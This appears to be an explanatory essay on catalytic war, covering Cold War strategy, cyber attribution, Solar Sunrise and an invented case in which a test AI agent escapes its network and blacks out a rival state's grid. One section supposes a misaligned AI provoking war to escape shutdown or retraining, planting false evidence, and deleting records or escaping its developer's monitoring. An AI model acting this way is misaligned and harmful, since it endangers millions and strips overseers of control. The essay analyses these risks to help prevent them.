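# AI incidents blamed on the wrong state and the risk of catalytic war

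## How an AI incident blamed on the wrong state could lead to war

A catalytic war is a war between two powers set off by a third party. The name comes from chemistry, where a catalyst starts a reaction between other substances and is left unchanged. During the Cold War, people feared that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately start a nuclear exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union. This never happened, as the Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* points out.

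AI has brought the idea back, partly because an AI system could play the third party's role without anyone planning it. In July 2026, AI systems belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face reported the break-in to the FBI without knowing who or what was responsible, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026). Both companies are American. The worry is that a similar incident could hit a power grid or a ministry in a country that would then blame a rival it already distrusts. No AI incident has yet led to a war in this way.

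In the original sense of "catalytic war", the third party wants the war. Catalytic escalation is the wider process in which a third party's act, intentionally or not, moves two rivals towards war. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, classifies it as unintentional escalation. This makes sense even when the third party planned it, since neither rival chose it.

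### Attribution, and acts that nobody ordered

Attribution means using technical, intelligence and political evidence to decide who carried out an attack. In *Escalation Dynamics and Conflict Termination in Cyberspace* (2012), Herbert Lin, a specialist in cyber policy, distinguishes two kinds of attribution. Technical attribution uses only the clues the attack left behind. All-source attribution adds every other kind of intelligence to reach a judgment, short of certain proof, about who is politically responsible.

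Lin thinks attributing a cyber intrusion is difficult but less hopeless than people often claim. It gets harder when the techniques are new, when the intruder makes no technical mistakes and leaks nothing, when the motive is unknown, and when the victim has to respond before there is time for a thorough investigation. An AI system acting on its own could meet several of these conditions at once. It may find a technique that no hacker has used before, and analysts who look for a political motive will find none or, worse, will invent one.

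Misattribution means blaming the wrong party, whether by mistake, because of someone's deception, or because that party is politically convenient to blame. A false flag is an operation that one party carries out and disguises as another's.

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser, a terminal or a network connection. A misaligned action is an act by an AI system that its developer or user neither wanted nor asked for. The nearest official term is "control incident", from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidelines by the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA). It covers significant "uninstructed" actions by an agent that compromise the limits its operator set. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that if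 an agent obeys commands an attacker hid in a web page, the agencies treat the act as instructed and so exclude it. That exclusion is useful here because a human attacker is behind such an act and has every reason to hide.

### The five links

For an AI incident to end in a war between two states that had no part in it, five things have to happen in order:

1. An incident does serious harm.
2. Its origin is unclear.
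3. The victim's government blames a rival, with enough confidence to act.
4. Its leaders retaliate before anyone corrects the error.
5. The rival, knowing itself innocent, sees unprovoked aggression and answers.

In this invented example, Arvia and Belmark are rival nuclear powers, and Corland has no dispute with either. One January, a software company in Corland is testing how well an AI agent can find security flaws. The agent leaves its test network through a connection that somebody forgot to close, reaches the control system of a power company in northern Arvia and opens the breakers on a main line. Four million people lose their heating, and by evening some hospital patients have died.

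Arvia's investigators discover that the intruder came through rented servers in Belmark and used a tool that Belmark's military hackers have also used. Neither fact proves much, since anyone can rent the servers and download the tool. But Belmark's army is holding exercises near the border, and on the second day Arvia's intelligence chief tells the president that Belmark did it. On the third day the president orders a cyberattack that cuts the power to Belmark's capital.

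Belmark's leaders know that they never touched Arvia's grid. Their neighbour has accused them falsely and then attacked them, and the obvious explanation to them is that Arvia wanted a pretext. On the fourth day they fire missiles at the base they think the attack came from. On the fifth day an engineer in Corland checks the test logs and finds that the agent had got into Arvia's grid.

The last step is more dangerous than an ordinary round of retaliation because Belmark is innocent. A guilty state would know what it was being punished for and could stop doing it, but Belmark doesn't have that option because it didn't cause the incident.

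### Correction time against decision time

A government that blames the wrong state for an incident may retaliate before the mistake is corrected. Correction time runs from the first blame (or from the incident, if nobody has yet blamed anyone) to a reliable finding of who or what caused the incident. Decision time runs from the same starting point to retaliation. Arvia's government retaliated on a false belief because its decision time was one day and the correction time was three days. If the engineer in Corland had read the logs on the second evening, the president would still have had to deal with a blackout and would have been furious with a foreign company, but would have had no reason to attack Belmark.

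A finding only matters if it reaches the decision-makers and they believe it. Belmark's denial does little to convince them, because a guilty Belmark would issue the same one. A lack of evidence doesn't clear Belmark either. Lin describes how a government that expects the worst of a rival will easily find evidence that seems to confirm the rival's involvement, and how it can attribute missing evidence to the rival's skill if the rival is technically advanced. The suspicion ends when someone, preferably whoever was responsible, explains what did happen.

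Arvia has a second chance to correct the error after it strikes and before Belmark responds. In that time, it can still learn the truth and admit its mistake. The admission would be humiliating, but it would come in time to prevent the missiles.

Breaking any one link keeps an incident from leading to war. Better protection for the grid prevents the harm, and good logs make the origin clear. A president who waits a week breaks the fourth link even if everyone around him blames Belmark. To use made-up numbers, if each of the four links that remain after a harmful incident holds one time in four once the earlier ones have held, war follows 1 in 256 such incidents. Halving the chance of any single link halves the chance of war. But one political condition can strengthen several links together. The Modern War Institute argues that leaders in a crisis tend to assume the worst about the other side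 and so take less care over attribution. If a crisis raises each of the four chances to one in two, war follows 1 in 16 harmful incidents.

Commentators disagree about how strong these links are. In July 2026 the journalist Robert Wright described a similar chain in NonZero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem*. In his scenario, a non-state group uses a commercial AI model to take down part of the US grid, American hawks blame China on circumstantial evidence, a president orders a similar attack on Chinese grids, and China's response escalates to missiles. Shashank Joshi of *The Economist* replied that Washington was unlikely to blame China for such an attack, and that even if it did, the evidence suggests that retaliation stays broadly limited. Wright answered that both points assume a president who appoints capable intelligence officials and listens to them.

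Wright shows that counting on restraint means making an assumption about people, but he does not show that restraint would fail, and he thinks such a war is unlikely within the next year or two. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026), a study of AI systems that can run cyberattacks by themselves, supports Joshi. It predicts that states will compete more in cyberspace but that the wish to avoid undue escalation will continue to restrain them. Joshi's evidence about limited retaliation is less reassuring if it comes from cases in which the accused state was guilty, because a guilty state has a reason to accept its punishment quietly.

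Whether an incident escalates may also depend on the geopolitical conditions at the time. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, argue that optimists and pessimists about cyber escalation are each partly right, and that the useful question is how cyber operations escalate under particular geopolitical conditions. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) raises the possibility that covert AI-enabled activity could turn a minor crisis into a major war without the usual intermediate steps. That would leave less time to correct a mistaken attribution, but it is a conjecture that no case yet supports.

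The response that decision-makers want seems to depend on whom they blame. In *Infinite Potential*, a crisis exercise by the American research organisation RAND, players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI.

### Three sources of the incident

The agent from Corland is only one way the chain of events could begin. It could also begin with a malfunction, a misaligned action or a deliberate attack by a third party, and the blackout might look much the same in each case. The cases differ in whether anyone intends the war and whether anyone is able and willing to admit responsibility.

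In a malfunction, the system fails at its job. For example, software that balances the load on Arvia's grid might misread a sensor and disconnect a region. Nobody intended harm, and the evidence is probably in the records of the power company that runs the software. Mistaken blame could be corrected quickly, unless the company fears lawsuits or a politician prefers to blame a foreign state.

In a misaligned action, the system works but does something nobody asked for. Again, nobody intends a war. The developer can admit what happened only if it notices, and the victim may well notice first. In July 2026, the security team at the UK's AI Security Institute saw unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, which is how the institute found out that agents it was testing had acted against real people and organisations (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). A developer with weaker monitoring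 might not have noticed. A developer that does notice must still be willing to speak. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that it coordinate with the affected parties and notify the government, but their guidelines are voluntary.

A confession also does not guarantee that the attack will stop. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) uses "loss of control" for situations in which operators cannot reliably predict, constrain or override what an AI system pursues. A developer in that position could clear Belmark of blame and still be unable to promise Arvia that its power will stay on.

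Deliberate attackers intend harm, but not always war. A criminal gang that shuts down a grid for ransom would probably be horrified to start a war, but it will keep quiet to stay out of prison. A provocateur does want war, so it stays silent and plants false evidence against the chosen culprit. The Modern War Institute describes a "double-sided" version in which the provocateur attacks both rivals and convinces each that the other did it. The danger continues even after the two sides start to calm down. *How to De-Escalate a Cyber Conflict* (2022) warns of "spoilers", third parties who want the fighting to continue and can exploit the difficulty of attribution to undermine peace efforts.

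So the same blackout can have very different correction times. After an accident, the correction time depends largely on how well the developer monitors its systems and how soon it reports the problem. After a provocation, nobody will come forward, and the accused state has to hope that the investigators are good and that its rival's leaders will wait for their findings. A rule requiring companies to report accidents would help Belmark after an accident but do almost nothing after a provocation.

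### False alarms and inadvertent escalation

Two other routes to an unwanted war resemble this one. The first is a false alarm, in which no attack has occurred. For example, a radar shows missiles that do not exist, or an intelligence report describes a threat that is not there. AI can cause false alarms too. *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* (Campbell, 2026) relays a CNN report that the United States nearly attacked a Chinese ship because it believed the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. According to a fuller retelling of the CNN story by the Slovenian news site 24ur, an analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and officials caught the error only shortly before troops were due to board. The account rests on CNN's sources, but if it is right, an AI error nearly caused a clash between two nuclear powers, with no third party involved and no attack to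 attribute. The officials had to determine whether the threat was real, whereas Arvia's investigators know the power is out and have to determine who caused it.

Inadvertent escalation occurs when one rival does something it did not expect the other to see as escalatory. The other side may correctly identify who acted. The mistake is about what the act meant, so the remedy is for the rivals to understand each other's thresholds for escalation, and forensic work will not help. Johnson warns that these categories overlap. For instance, a third party's false-flag operation against a state's nuclear command systems could lead that state to expect a first strike from its rival.

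AI agents make the boundary harder to draw. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, described a case to Channel 4 News in *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* (2026) in which an American AI agent hacks a Chinese website, or a Chinese agent an American one, and each government needs a way to convince the other that it did not intend the attack. If Beijing correctly traced the intrusion to computers in the United States but then blamed the US government, that would still be misattribution, because attribution in Lin's sense is about political responsibility. But the accused state in this case knows less than Belmark did. If the company behind the agent had not yet noticed what it was doing, Washington could sincerely but wrongly deny that the attack came from America.

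## Catalytic war in Cold War strategy and its revival for AI

In the late 1950s, strategists worried that a third country would attack one superpower with a nuclear weapon, hide its part in the attack and let the other superpower take the blame. This would be deliberate, unlike the accident in Corland. *The Rationale of Catalytic War* (1959), by the Australian political scientist Arthur Lee Burns, examined why a government might try this. *A theory of catalytic war* (Kobe, 1962) followed in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at RAND, discussed catalytic war in *The Arms Race and Some of Its Hazards* (1960) as one of several ways a nuclear war could begin, alongside accident, miscalculation and a calculated attack.

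(Scholars of nuclear strategy also use the phrase "catalytic posture" for something different, in which a small nuclear state hints that it may use its weapons so that a powerful patron will step in to help it.)

### What the catalyst stood to gain

The obvious suspect was an ambitious power weaker than the two superpowers. If the United States and the Soviet Union wrecked each other, a country that stayed out of the war would be among the strongest left. Americans tended to think of China, which was hostile to them and was falling out with Moscow. As nuclear weapons spread, there would be more countries to suspect.

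The catalyst had to get a nuclear weapon to its target without anyone tracing it. The victim then had to blame the other superpower and launch a large nuclear strike before learning who was responsible. To gain anything, the catalyst then had to stay out of the war and survive the fallout and the collapse of world trade.

A little algebra shows how poor a bet this was for a country that was doing tolerably well. Suppose that success is worth G to the catalyst and that exposure costs it L, which could mean national destruction, since both superpowers would want to punish it. Success has probability p, exposure before the war has probability q, and otherwise nothing changes. The plot is then worth trying only if pG > qL. If exposure would cost ten times what success would bring, success has to be more than ten times as likely as exposure. (This is only an illustration, and it leaves out the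 moral objection to killing hundreds of millions of people.)

The bet looks better to a country that already faces disaster. If it will lose D by doing nothing, the condition becomes p(G + D) > q(L − D). With G = 1, L = 10 and D = 8, success needs to be only a little over a fifth as likely as exposure, because success would leave the country 9 better off than doing nothing and exposure would leave it only 2 worse off.

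China is a desperate catalyst of this kind in one of Kahn's examples. Hard-pressed, perhaps over Taiwan, it tells Moscow that it will attack the United States the next day and that the Americans will strike the Soviet Union in any case, so the Soviets may as well join in. Kahn admitted that this was somewhat implausible as stated. He also considered widening the definition of catalytic war to any case in which a nation draws larger ones into a conflict, which would make the First World War catalytic. China's plan in the example relies on the Americans being unwilling or unable to treat the two communist powers separately, not on disguise. The AI cases are closer to the older plot because they depend on the victim blaming the wrong culprit.

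### Why strategists doubted that it would work

Many strategists considered the idea unworkable, as Johnson (2021) acknowledges in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, and others mentioned it only as an afterthought to the dangers of surprise attack and escalation. The scheme required the victim to misread fairly strong evidence. A Soviet surprise attack would have had to destroy as many American bombers and missiles as possible, because the United States would retaliate with whatever survived. A single warhead on a city would have left nearly all of those weapons intact. A president who saw one explosion and no further attack would have had good reason to suspect an accident or a third party.

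Sending more warheads would have made the attack look more Soviet, but few countries had more to send, and a larger attack is harder to hide. Radar could show where a missile came from. A bomb smuggled in by ship would avoid radar, but it would be an implausible way for Moscow to start a world war. Scientists could also study the fallout for clues to the weapon's design.

Catalytic war also depended on the victim having a reason to retaliate quickly. In 1960, *Air Force Magazine* introduced *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, an essay by the Harvard economist Thomas Schelling, with a call for nuclear forces that could survive an attack, as protection against false alarms and attacks inspired by mischief as well as a deliberate first strike. A president whose submarines will survive has time to find out who fired before he responds, which he doesn't have if he expects to lose most of his missiles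 within the hour.

A passage in the Hudson Institute's *Some problems in the near future* suggests that the catalyst could not have drawn the superpowers into war by attacking a smaller country instead. It describes a reckless leader who destroys a victim's forces and presents the world with an accomplished fact. Other nations would be indignant but probably would not start a nuclear war to avenge the victim. An alliance might change that, but the catalyst could not count on it.

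These objections are convincing in calm periods but weaker in a crisis, when each side already expects the other to strike and has its missiles on alert. A single explosion might then look like the start of the expected attack. The success of the Cold War plot therefore depended less on the catalyst's skill than on how nervous the superpowers were when it acted.

### Moscow's proposal of 1970

The Soviet government took catalytic war seriously enough to raise it in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in 1969. In Vienna in April 1970, the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, called for steps to reduce the chance of war through a "provocative attack by a third party". His American counterpart, Gerard Smith, reported this in a telegram that appears in a note to Smith's *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation*. Semenov's only concrete example was a geographic limit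 on the patrols of submarines carrying nuclear missiles.

Such a limit might have helped with attribution, since a missile launched from waters closed to both superpowers would probably have belonged to someone else. It would also have kept American submarines further from Soviet cities, so the Americans had reason to wonder which purpose mattered more to Moscow.

President Nixon was thinking about China too. In June 1970 his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, reported that the Soviet idea of a limited agreement was to restrict missile defences to protection against attacks by third countries. Nixon underlined parts of the report and wrote "very significant! China" beside this passage, according to the State Department's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*.

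Kissinger later described the Soviet proposal in his memoir *White House Years* (1979). Under the proposal, if either government learned of a planned provocation, the two would act together to prevent it, or jointly punish the guilty party if they were too late. Kissinger took this as an offer of an alliance against China.

In July 1970, Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, told Kissinger that he himself had doubts about one clause because people might read too much into it, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. He said Moscow would not insist on the clause. Its political priority was to have some agreement on provocative attack. Kissinger deferred his reply on that and said Nixon would not separate the parts of a SALT agreement, although the United States was willing in principle to discuss accidental war.

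A pact to punish provocateurs requires the two partners to agree on who was responsible for an attack. If a bomb had gone off in Vladivostok and Moscow had blamed Beijing, Washington would have had to accept the Soviet evidence or break its promise. A mistaken or dishonest accusation could then have brought both superpowers into a war with China, the kind of catalytic war the treaty was meant to prevent.

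Provocative attacks came up again in the Helsinki round that followed and in later talks between Kissinger and Dobrynin, according to the State Department's index to its SALT documents. But the part about accidents moved ahead without the part about punishment. By July 1971, Washington was seeking better relations with China, the country that Moscow had wanted to restrain. That month, shortly after his secret trip to Beijing, Kissinger told Dobrynin that the United States was ready to proceed with the accidental war treaty separately, according to another State Department *Memorandum of Conversation*.

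### What the 1971 agreement required

The two governments concluded the agreement on 30 September 1971, together with another to improve their hotline, as Barnaby (1972), in *SALT and the Strategic Balance*, records. People usually call it the Accidents Measures Agreement. Its first article commits each side to maintain and improve its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The next five cover what the sides must or may tell each other:

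- **Article 2** requires immediate notice of any accidental, unauthorised or otherwise unexplained incident that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The country that owns the weapon must also do all it can to make it harmless or destroy it.
- **Article 3** requires immediate notice when missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or when there are signs of interference with those systems or their communications. The same condition applies, that the event could create a risk of nuclear war between the two.
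- **Article 4** requires advance notice of planned missile launches that will go beyond a country's own territory in the direction of the other.
- **Article 5** deals with other unexplained nuclear incidents. Each side must act so as to reduce the chance that the other misinterprets it. It may also volunteer information or ask for some, but it has no duty to do either.
- **Article 6** makes the hotline, which dates from 1963, the main channel for urgent messages.

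The remaining articles cover consultation, duration and entry into force. The agreement doesn't mention third countries or commit the parties to punish anyone, but it is still useful against a third party trying to provoke a war between them. If a stray warhead explodes in Ohio, Moscow can tell Washington what it knows before Washington decides how to respond. The word "unexplained" means that neither side has to identify the culprit before contacting the other. Article 3 also covers a hacker who tampers with the radars, although the negotiators were presumably thinking of jamming and sabotage.

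But the agreement is narrow. If Arvia and Belmark had signed an identical one, the blackout in northern Arvia would have triggered these duties only if it had also disturbed the missile warning system. Even then, Belmark would have had nothing to report, and Corland would not have been a party to the agreement.

### Catalysis without a bomb

In a 2012 article on cyber escalation, Herbert Lin applied the idea of catalytic war to computer networks, listing catalytic escalation alongside deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation. The sequence is the same as in the Cold War scenario, except that the first move is a network intrusion.

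That change weakens the best of the old objections, which was that a single nuclear explosion would look suspicious because it made no sense as a Soviet first strike. A rival might well launch a single cyberattack on a power company or a ministry, since states routinely break into each other's networks without meaning to start a war. The catalyst no longer has to imitate a massive attack or obtain a missile or a bomb, and if its first attempt fails, it can try again without having given itself away.

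But a smaller provocation tends to call for a smaller response. A president who thinks Moscow has broken into a power company has many options short of the all-out launch he might order if he thought Moscow had destroyed Chicago, and most of them leave time for somebody to find the error. The cyber version makes the first links of the chain easier to complete but the last one harder, because a limited exchange has to grow into a war. In the earlier bet, it lowers the chance of exposure, q, but may also lower the chance of success, p.

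### Johnson's non-state catalyst

James Johnson's 2021 article on catalytic nuclear war shifts attention to non-state groups without nuclear weapons. He compares three ways such a group could cause a nuclear disaster. It could try to acquire a nuclear weapon, build a "dirty bomb" that scatters radioactive material, or provoke nuclear-armed states into using their weapons, which is catalysis. Johnson argues that digital technology is making catalysis more practical. He thinks AI creates new ways for a nuclear confrontation to start by accident and makes existing ones worse, particularly when leaders are not reasoning well.

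One way to start a catalytic war is to fake the warning of an attack. Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood* (2023), a set of research notes by Oliver Guest, describes how a state or terrorist group might use AI-assisted hacking to make an early warning system show incoming missiles. The leaders of the country that was hacked would then order a real attack in response.

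For this to work, the hackers have to reach military systems that are separate from the public internet and often old. They also have to fool more than one kind of sensor, since the United States seeks confirmation of a launch from both satellites and radar. And the leaders have to be willing to fire on warning alone, before anything has landed. Guest notes that even without a successful intrusion, leaders who believe somebody could have hacked the system are no longer reassured by a blank screen. They might fear that missiles are coming and that hackers have blinded the radar.

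The other route is to deceive leaders about their rival's plans. In one of Johnson's scenarios, a state hires hackers to make a deepfake, an AI-generated recording, of another country's senior commanders plotting a pre-emptive strike on a nuclear rival. The hackers leak it into the rival's intelligence systems, which use AI to collect and analyse information. The rival believes the recording is genuine and escalates. The country whose commanders appeared in it sees preparations for an attack and strikes first.

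This scenario avoids one difficulty of the Cold War plot, because the catalyst does not have to attack anyone, but it has others. A real plan to strike would leave other traces, such as missile crews recalled from leave and submarines putting to sea, and an intelligence service that found none would have reason to doubt the recording. The leak has to reach people who will act on it before a sceptical analyst sees it. The accused government also has to choose a first strike over a denial and a telephone call. These conditions are easier to meet when both armies are already mobilising, and Johnson may have this in mind when he stresses bad reasoning.

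Guest guessed that AI would make nuclear war over the next 30 years about 30% more likely than it would otherwise be, assuming no transformative AI arrives. He attributed roughly a fifth of that increase to leaders having worse information, a category that includes both hacked warnings and deepfakes. That is a relative increase of about 6%. If the chance of nuclear war were otherwise 10%, worse information would raise it to 10.6%, and only some of the extra 0.6 percentage points would involve a third party trying to cause a war.

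Rethink Priorities presents these figures as subjective and says they could change a lot with more careful work. They rest mostly on reading from early 2022, before AI agents could break into companies. They are still useful for keeping the risk in proportion, because catalytic war by deepfake can be a real possibility even if most of the nuclear risk from AI lies elsewhere.

### Singer's doubts about AI and nuclear war

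The strategist Peter W. Singer agrees, though he sees the risk in different places. In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026), he criticises the attention given to machines that launch nuclear weapons. He cites a King's College London study in which language models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises, but argues that no government will put a language model in that position.

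Singer gives several reasons. Nobody has data from past nuclear wars to train such a system on, and an enemy could manipulate its inputs. An American defence law for 2025 calls for a human in the loop, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Above all, politicians do not hand over the most important decision of their lives. Militaries want AI to find moving targets, but nuclear weapons are mostly aimed at large targets chosen in advance. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

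This is a good argument against the film version of the danger, but it hardly applies to Johnson's. A catalytic war requires a human leader with a false belief, not a machine that can launch missiles, and Singer thinks AI is making false beliefs more common. He says that leaders in the United States and Pakistan have reacted to AI-generated images and spread them online. The Chinese military has run wargames in which AI systems distort each other's picture of the battle.

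He also worries that leaders understand neither their own AI nor their rival's. Before 1914, many believed that railways and fast-firing guns favoured whoever attacked first, and AI Frontiers argues that a similar belief about AI exists today. A government that holds this belief will be less willing to wait for investigators. It will also struggle to rule out a rival as the source of an unfamiliar attack, because AI capabilities can't be counted the way warheads can.

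Singer may be too trusting of leaders when he says they would not blindly follow an AI's advice against their own judgment. The chatbot error that CNN reported, about the cargo of a Chinese ship, had passed through an analyst before it reached anyone who could order a boarding. Even a president who would never take a chatbot's advice may act on an intelligence briefing without knowing that a chatbot helped write it.

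His other concern is that leaders may have less time to decide. They traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming missile strike and choose a response. Manoeuvring hypersonic weapons could cut this to less than ten because they evade detection for longer. People under such pressure tend to stick with the first idea they hear. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first days but had time to reject them.

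Singer therefore wants governments to regulate hypersonic weapons before they worry about AI launching missiles. This would help against a catalyst who fakes a missile attack, because a few more minutes might be enough to expose the fake. It would help much less after a cyberattack of unknown origin, because the government already has days to respond but doesn't know who attacked it.

### An AI that provokes the war itself

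Singer and Johnson both assume that people want the war or blunder into it. A misaligned AI could also be the catalyst in the original sense, if it provoked the war on purpose. An accident like the one in Corland requires no intent, so saying that an AI provoked a war deliberately is a much stronger claim and needs its own evidence.

An AI could have a motive to start such a war without being hostile to anyone. Suppose it is pursuing a goal that its developers did not intend, and they are about to shut it down or retrain it. If the two strongest governments were at war with each other, they would have less attention to spare for the AI. Like Kahn's desperate country, an AI that expects to be shut down or retrained soon has little to fear from being caught, so it might take risks that an ambitious government would refuse.

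However, the catalyst is supposed to stay out of the war, and an AI would find this very hard. It runs on computers in data centres, which need electricity, cooling, spare parts and people to fit them. A nuclear war between the United States and China would threaten all of these. A limited clash would suit the AI better, but it would have no reliable way to keep the clash limited. The motive makes sense only if the AI can do without people, does not care what happens to it afterwards, or has planned badly. Bad planning is possible, since a misaligned AI can also be a poor strategist.

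To start a catalytic war, an AI system would need to break into a sensitive target, leave evidence that pointed to the victim's rival, and choose a moment when the victim was ready to believe it. It would also have to hide all this from the company running it. It would not need launch codes, because human leaders would order the launch.

That last requirement gives investigators an advantage they lack against a human provocateur. The developer does not want the war and may hold records of what the AI did. If the developer finds them in time, it can come forward, as the engineer in Corland could have done. To prevent this, the AI would have to delete or falsify the records, or escape to computers that its developer does not monitor. Good monitoring inside AI companies would therefore help even against deliberate provocation, if the provocateur was one of their own systems.

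In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), RAND researchers Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon examined a more extreme outcome, whether an AI could cause human extinction, with nuclear war as one of three possible routes. They concluded that an AI would need to aim for extinction, control important physical systems, be able to persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection, and be able to keep running without human maintenance. They doubted that nuclear war would cause extinction even then, because people are numerous and widely dispersed, and the world's roughly 12,000 warheads would probably not produce enough fallout or soot to kill everyone.

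Their doubts apply less directly to catalytic war. A war that killed a tenth of humanity would be the worst event in history but would not be extinction. An AI that only wanted a distraction would not need to control any arsenal, and its plan would not require killing everyone. But in either case, an AI that wanted to outlast the war would need to operate without human maintenance. An AI that could already run its own power stations and chip factories would lose less from a nuclear war, but it would also depend less on the people it was trying to distract.

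## Solar Sunrise and other cyberattacks blamed on the wrong party

The catalysts in these scenarios are ambitious governments, terrorists or scheming machines. In February 1998, two teenagers in California and an older one in Israel nearly became catalysts unintentionally. They broke into American military networks while the United States was preparing to attack Iraq, and senior Pentagon officials wondered whether Iraq was responsible. The episode became known as Solar Sunrise.

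### Three weeks in February 1998

Iraq had expelled American weapons inspectors in October 1997 and declared three sites off limits in January 1998. By 6 February, the United States was sending about 2,000 Marines and a third aircraft carrier to the Gulf, and military action seemed imminent, according to the National Security Archive (2023), which publishes declassified documents.

Early on Monday 2 February, analysts at an Air Force monitoring centre in Texas saw warnings of intrusions into about half a dozen networks. They usually saw hundreds of suspicious entries a day, but these warnings followed a pattern, according to The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security*. The intrusions appeared to come from Harvard, then from other educational institutions in Utah and Texas, and exploited a flaw in Solaris, an operating system common on military computers. The Air Force alerted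 the FBI the next day, according to *Items Proposed for Dissemination to the NSC*, a 1998 memo by the FBI's director, Louis Freeh.

By late February the FBI knew of at least 11 compromised military systems. None held classified information, but the intruders had reached the logistics, administration and accounting systems that the military needs to deploy its forces.

Some of the intrusions came through Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few gateways into Iraq. Early in the investigation, John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, told President Clinton that the intrusions might be the first shots of a cyber war, perhaps by Iraq.

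Accounts differ on how firmly Hamre believed that Iraq was responsible. The Register later wrote that he and other officials became convinced that Iraq was trying to disrupt the deployment. In Kozaryn (1998), *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers*, Hamre said that after about a week officials thought they were probably dealing with ordinary hackers, but could not be sure because of a foreign link. He said this within weeks of the events, though by then he knew Iraq was not responsible and may have remembered his doubts about its involvement as stronger than they were.

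To find the source, investigators had to trace the connection back through a chain of computers. American law required a court order to trace it past the nearest internet provider, and investigators sought nine. The chain included sites in the Emirates, Germany, France, Israel and Taiwan. Meanwhile, investigators let the hackers continue but steered them towards already compromised systems and fed them worthless files. The trace ended at a house in Cloverdale, California.

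On 25 February, agents searched the homes of two boys, using a warrant based partly on a wiretap. Both confessed in front of their parents and told the agents about the Israeli, Ehud Tenenbaum, who called himself "The Analyzer". According to Hamre, when one of the boys was asked why he had done it, he said, "It's the power, dude." American agents flew to Israel on 14 March, and Tenenbaum was under house arrest within days.

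The correction time was therefore about 23 days from the first alarm. The United States was considering bombing Iraq for other reasons, and might have done so sooner than that. On 23 February, two days before the searches, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan reached a deal with Iraq on inspections that removed the immediate reason for strikes. The chain broke at the third link because officials suspected Iraq but never blamed it with enough confidence to act.

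### From a log file to an accusation

In *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2014), Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan describe attribution as a gradual reduction of uncertainty. Technicians ask how the intruder got in, analysts ask what kind of operation it was, and leaders ask who was responsible and why. Investigators can often establish how an intrusion happened from computer records, but they rely much more on judgment to conclude why it happened.

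Investigators usually start with technical traces, such as a suspicious internet address, a program that matches known malware, or a familiar sequence of actions. In Solar Sunrise, the main trace was the Solaris flaw, which showed how the hackers got in. It did little to identify them, because hackers had been exploiting it for about a year and many military administrators had ignored an instruction to fix it. Rarer tools leave fewer suspects. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, required so much inside knowledge and testing that few governments could have built it.

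**Infrastructure** means the computers an intruder works through, which may be hijacked, rented or owned. Rented machines can lead investigators to a customer's registration records, and groups often reuse the same machines in several operations. Emirnet was this kind of clue. A hacker in Iraq might well have had to go through it, but hackers elsewhere could use it too, and there were far more of them.

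Analysts recognise a group by its habits, known as **tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs)**. Hackers reuse software to save effort, and many keep office hours. When the United States indicted five Chinese military officers in 2014, it noted that activity on the systems they used to control hacked computers dropped at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, matching working hours in Shanghai. Rid and Buchanan warn that such patterns are easy to fake.

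The pattern of attacks can also mislead when nobody is faking anything. Rid and Buchanan suggest that repeated attacks on the same target, or attacks on many targets, may point to a large organisation. In 1998, Pentagon officials were worried because the intrusions were unusually frequent and systematic, but teenagers repeating one trick can produce the same pattern.

Intelligence from other sources can connect a computer to a person or a government. In Moonlight Maze, another series of intrusions that came to light in 1998, American investigators combined the forensic evidence with intercepted communications and human sources. They also checked old aerial images of suspect buildings for newly installed communications equipment. They attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. In Solar Sunrise, the wiretap and the confessions established who was responsible.

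Motive is harder to establish. Iraq had an obvious reason to disrupt an American deployment, which made the Emirnet clue more alarming but was not evidence that Iraq had attacked. The day after the boys confessed, Democracy Now!'s *Hackers Mount Electronic Assault on U.S. Military Computer Systems* (1998) reported officials' statement that no evidence had emerged of an attempt to disrupt the deployment.

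Investigators can also leave the real culprit off their list of suspects. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, uses a standard list of attackers: states, criminals, terrorists, political activists, thrill seekers and insiders. The Cloverdale boys were thrill seekers, but an AI agent acting without instructions does not fit any of these categories.

The decision to name someone is political. Governments choose how much to spend on an investigation, when the evidence is good enough to act on, and how plainly to accuse. In a 2012 speech, US defence secretary Leon Panetta described an attack on the Saudi oil company Aramco and brought up Iran a few paragraphs later, without explicitly linking the two. The 2014 indictment, by contrast, named five officers and described what they had allegedly stolen.

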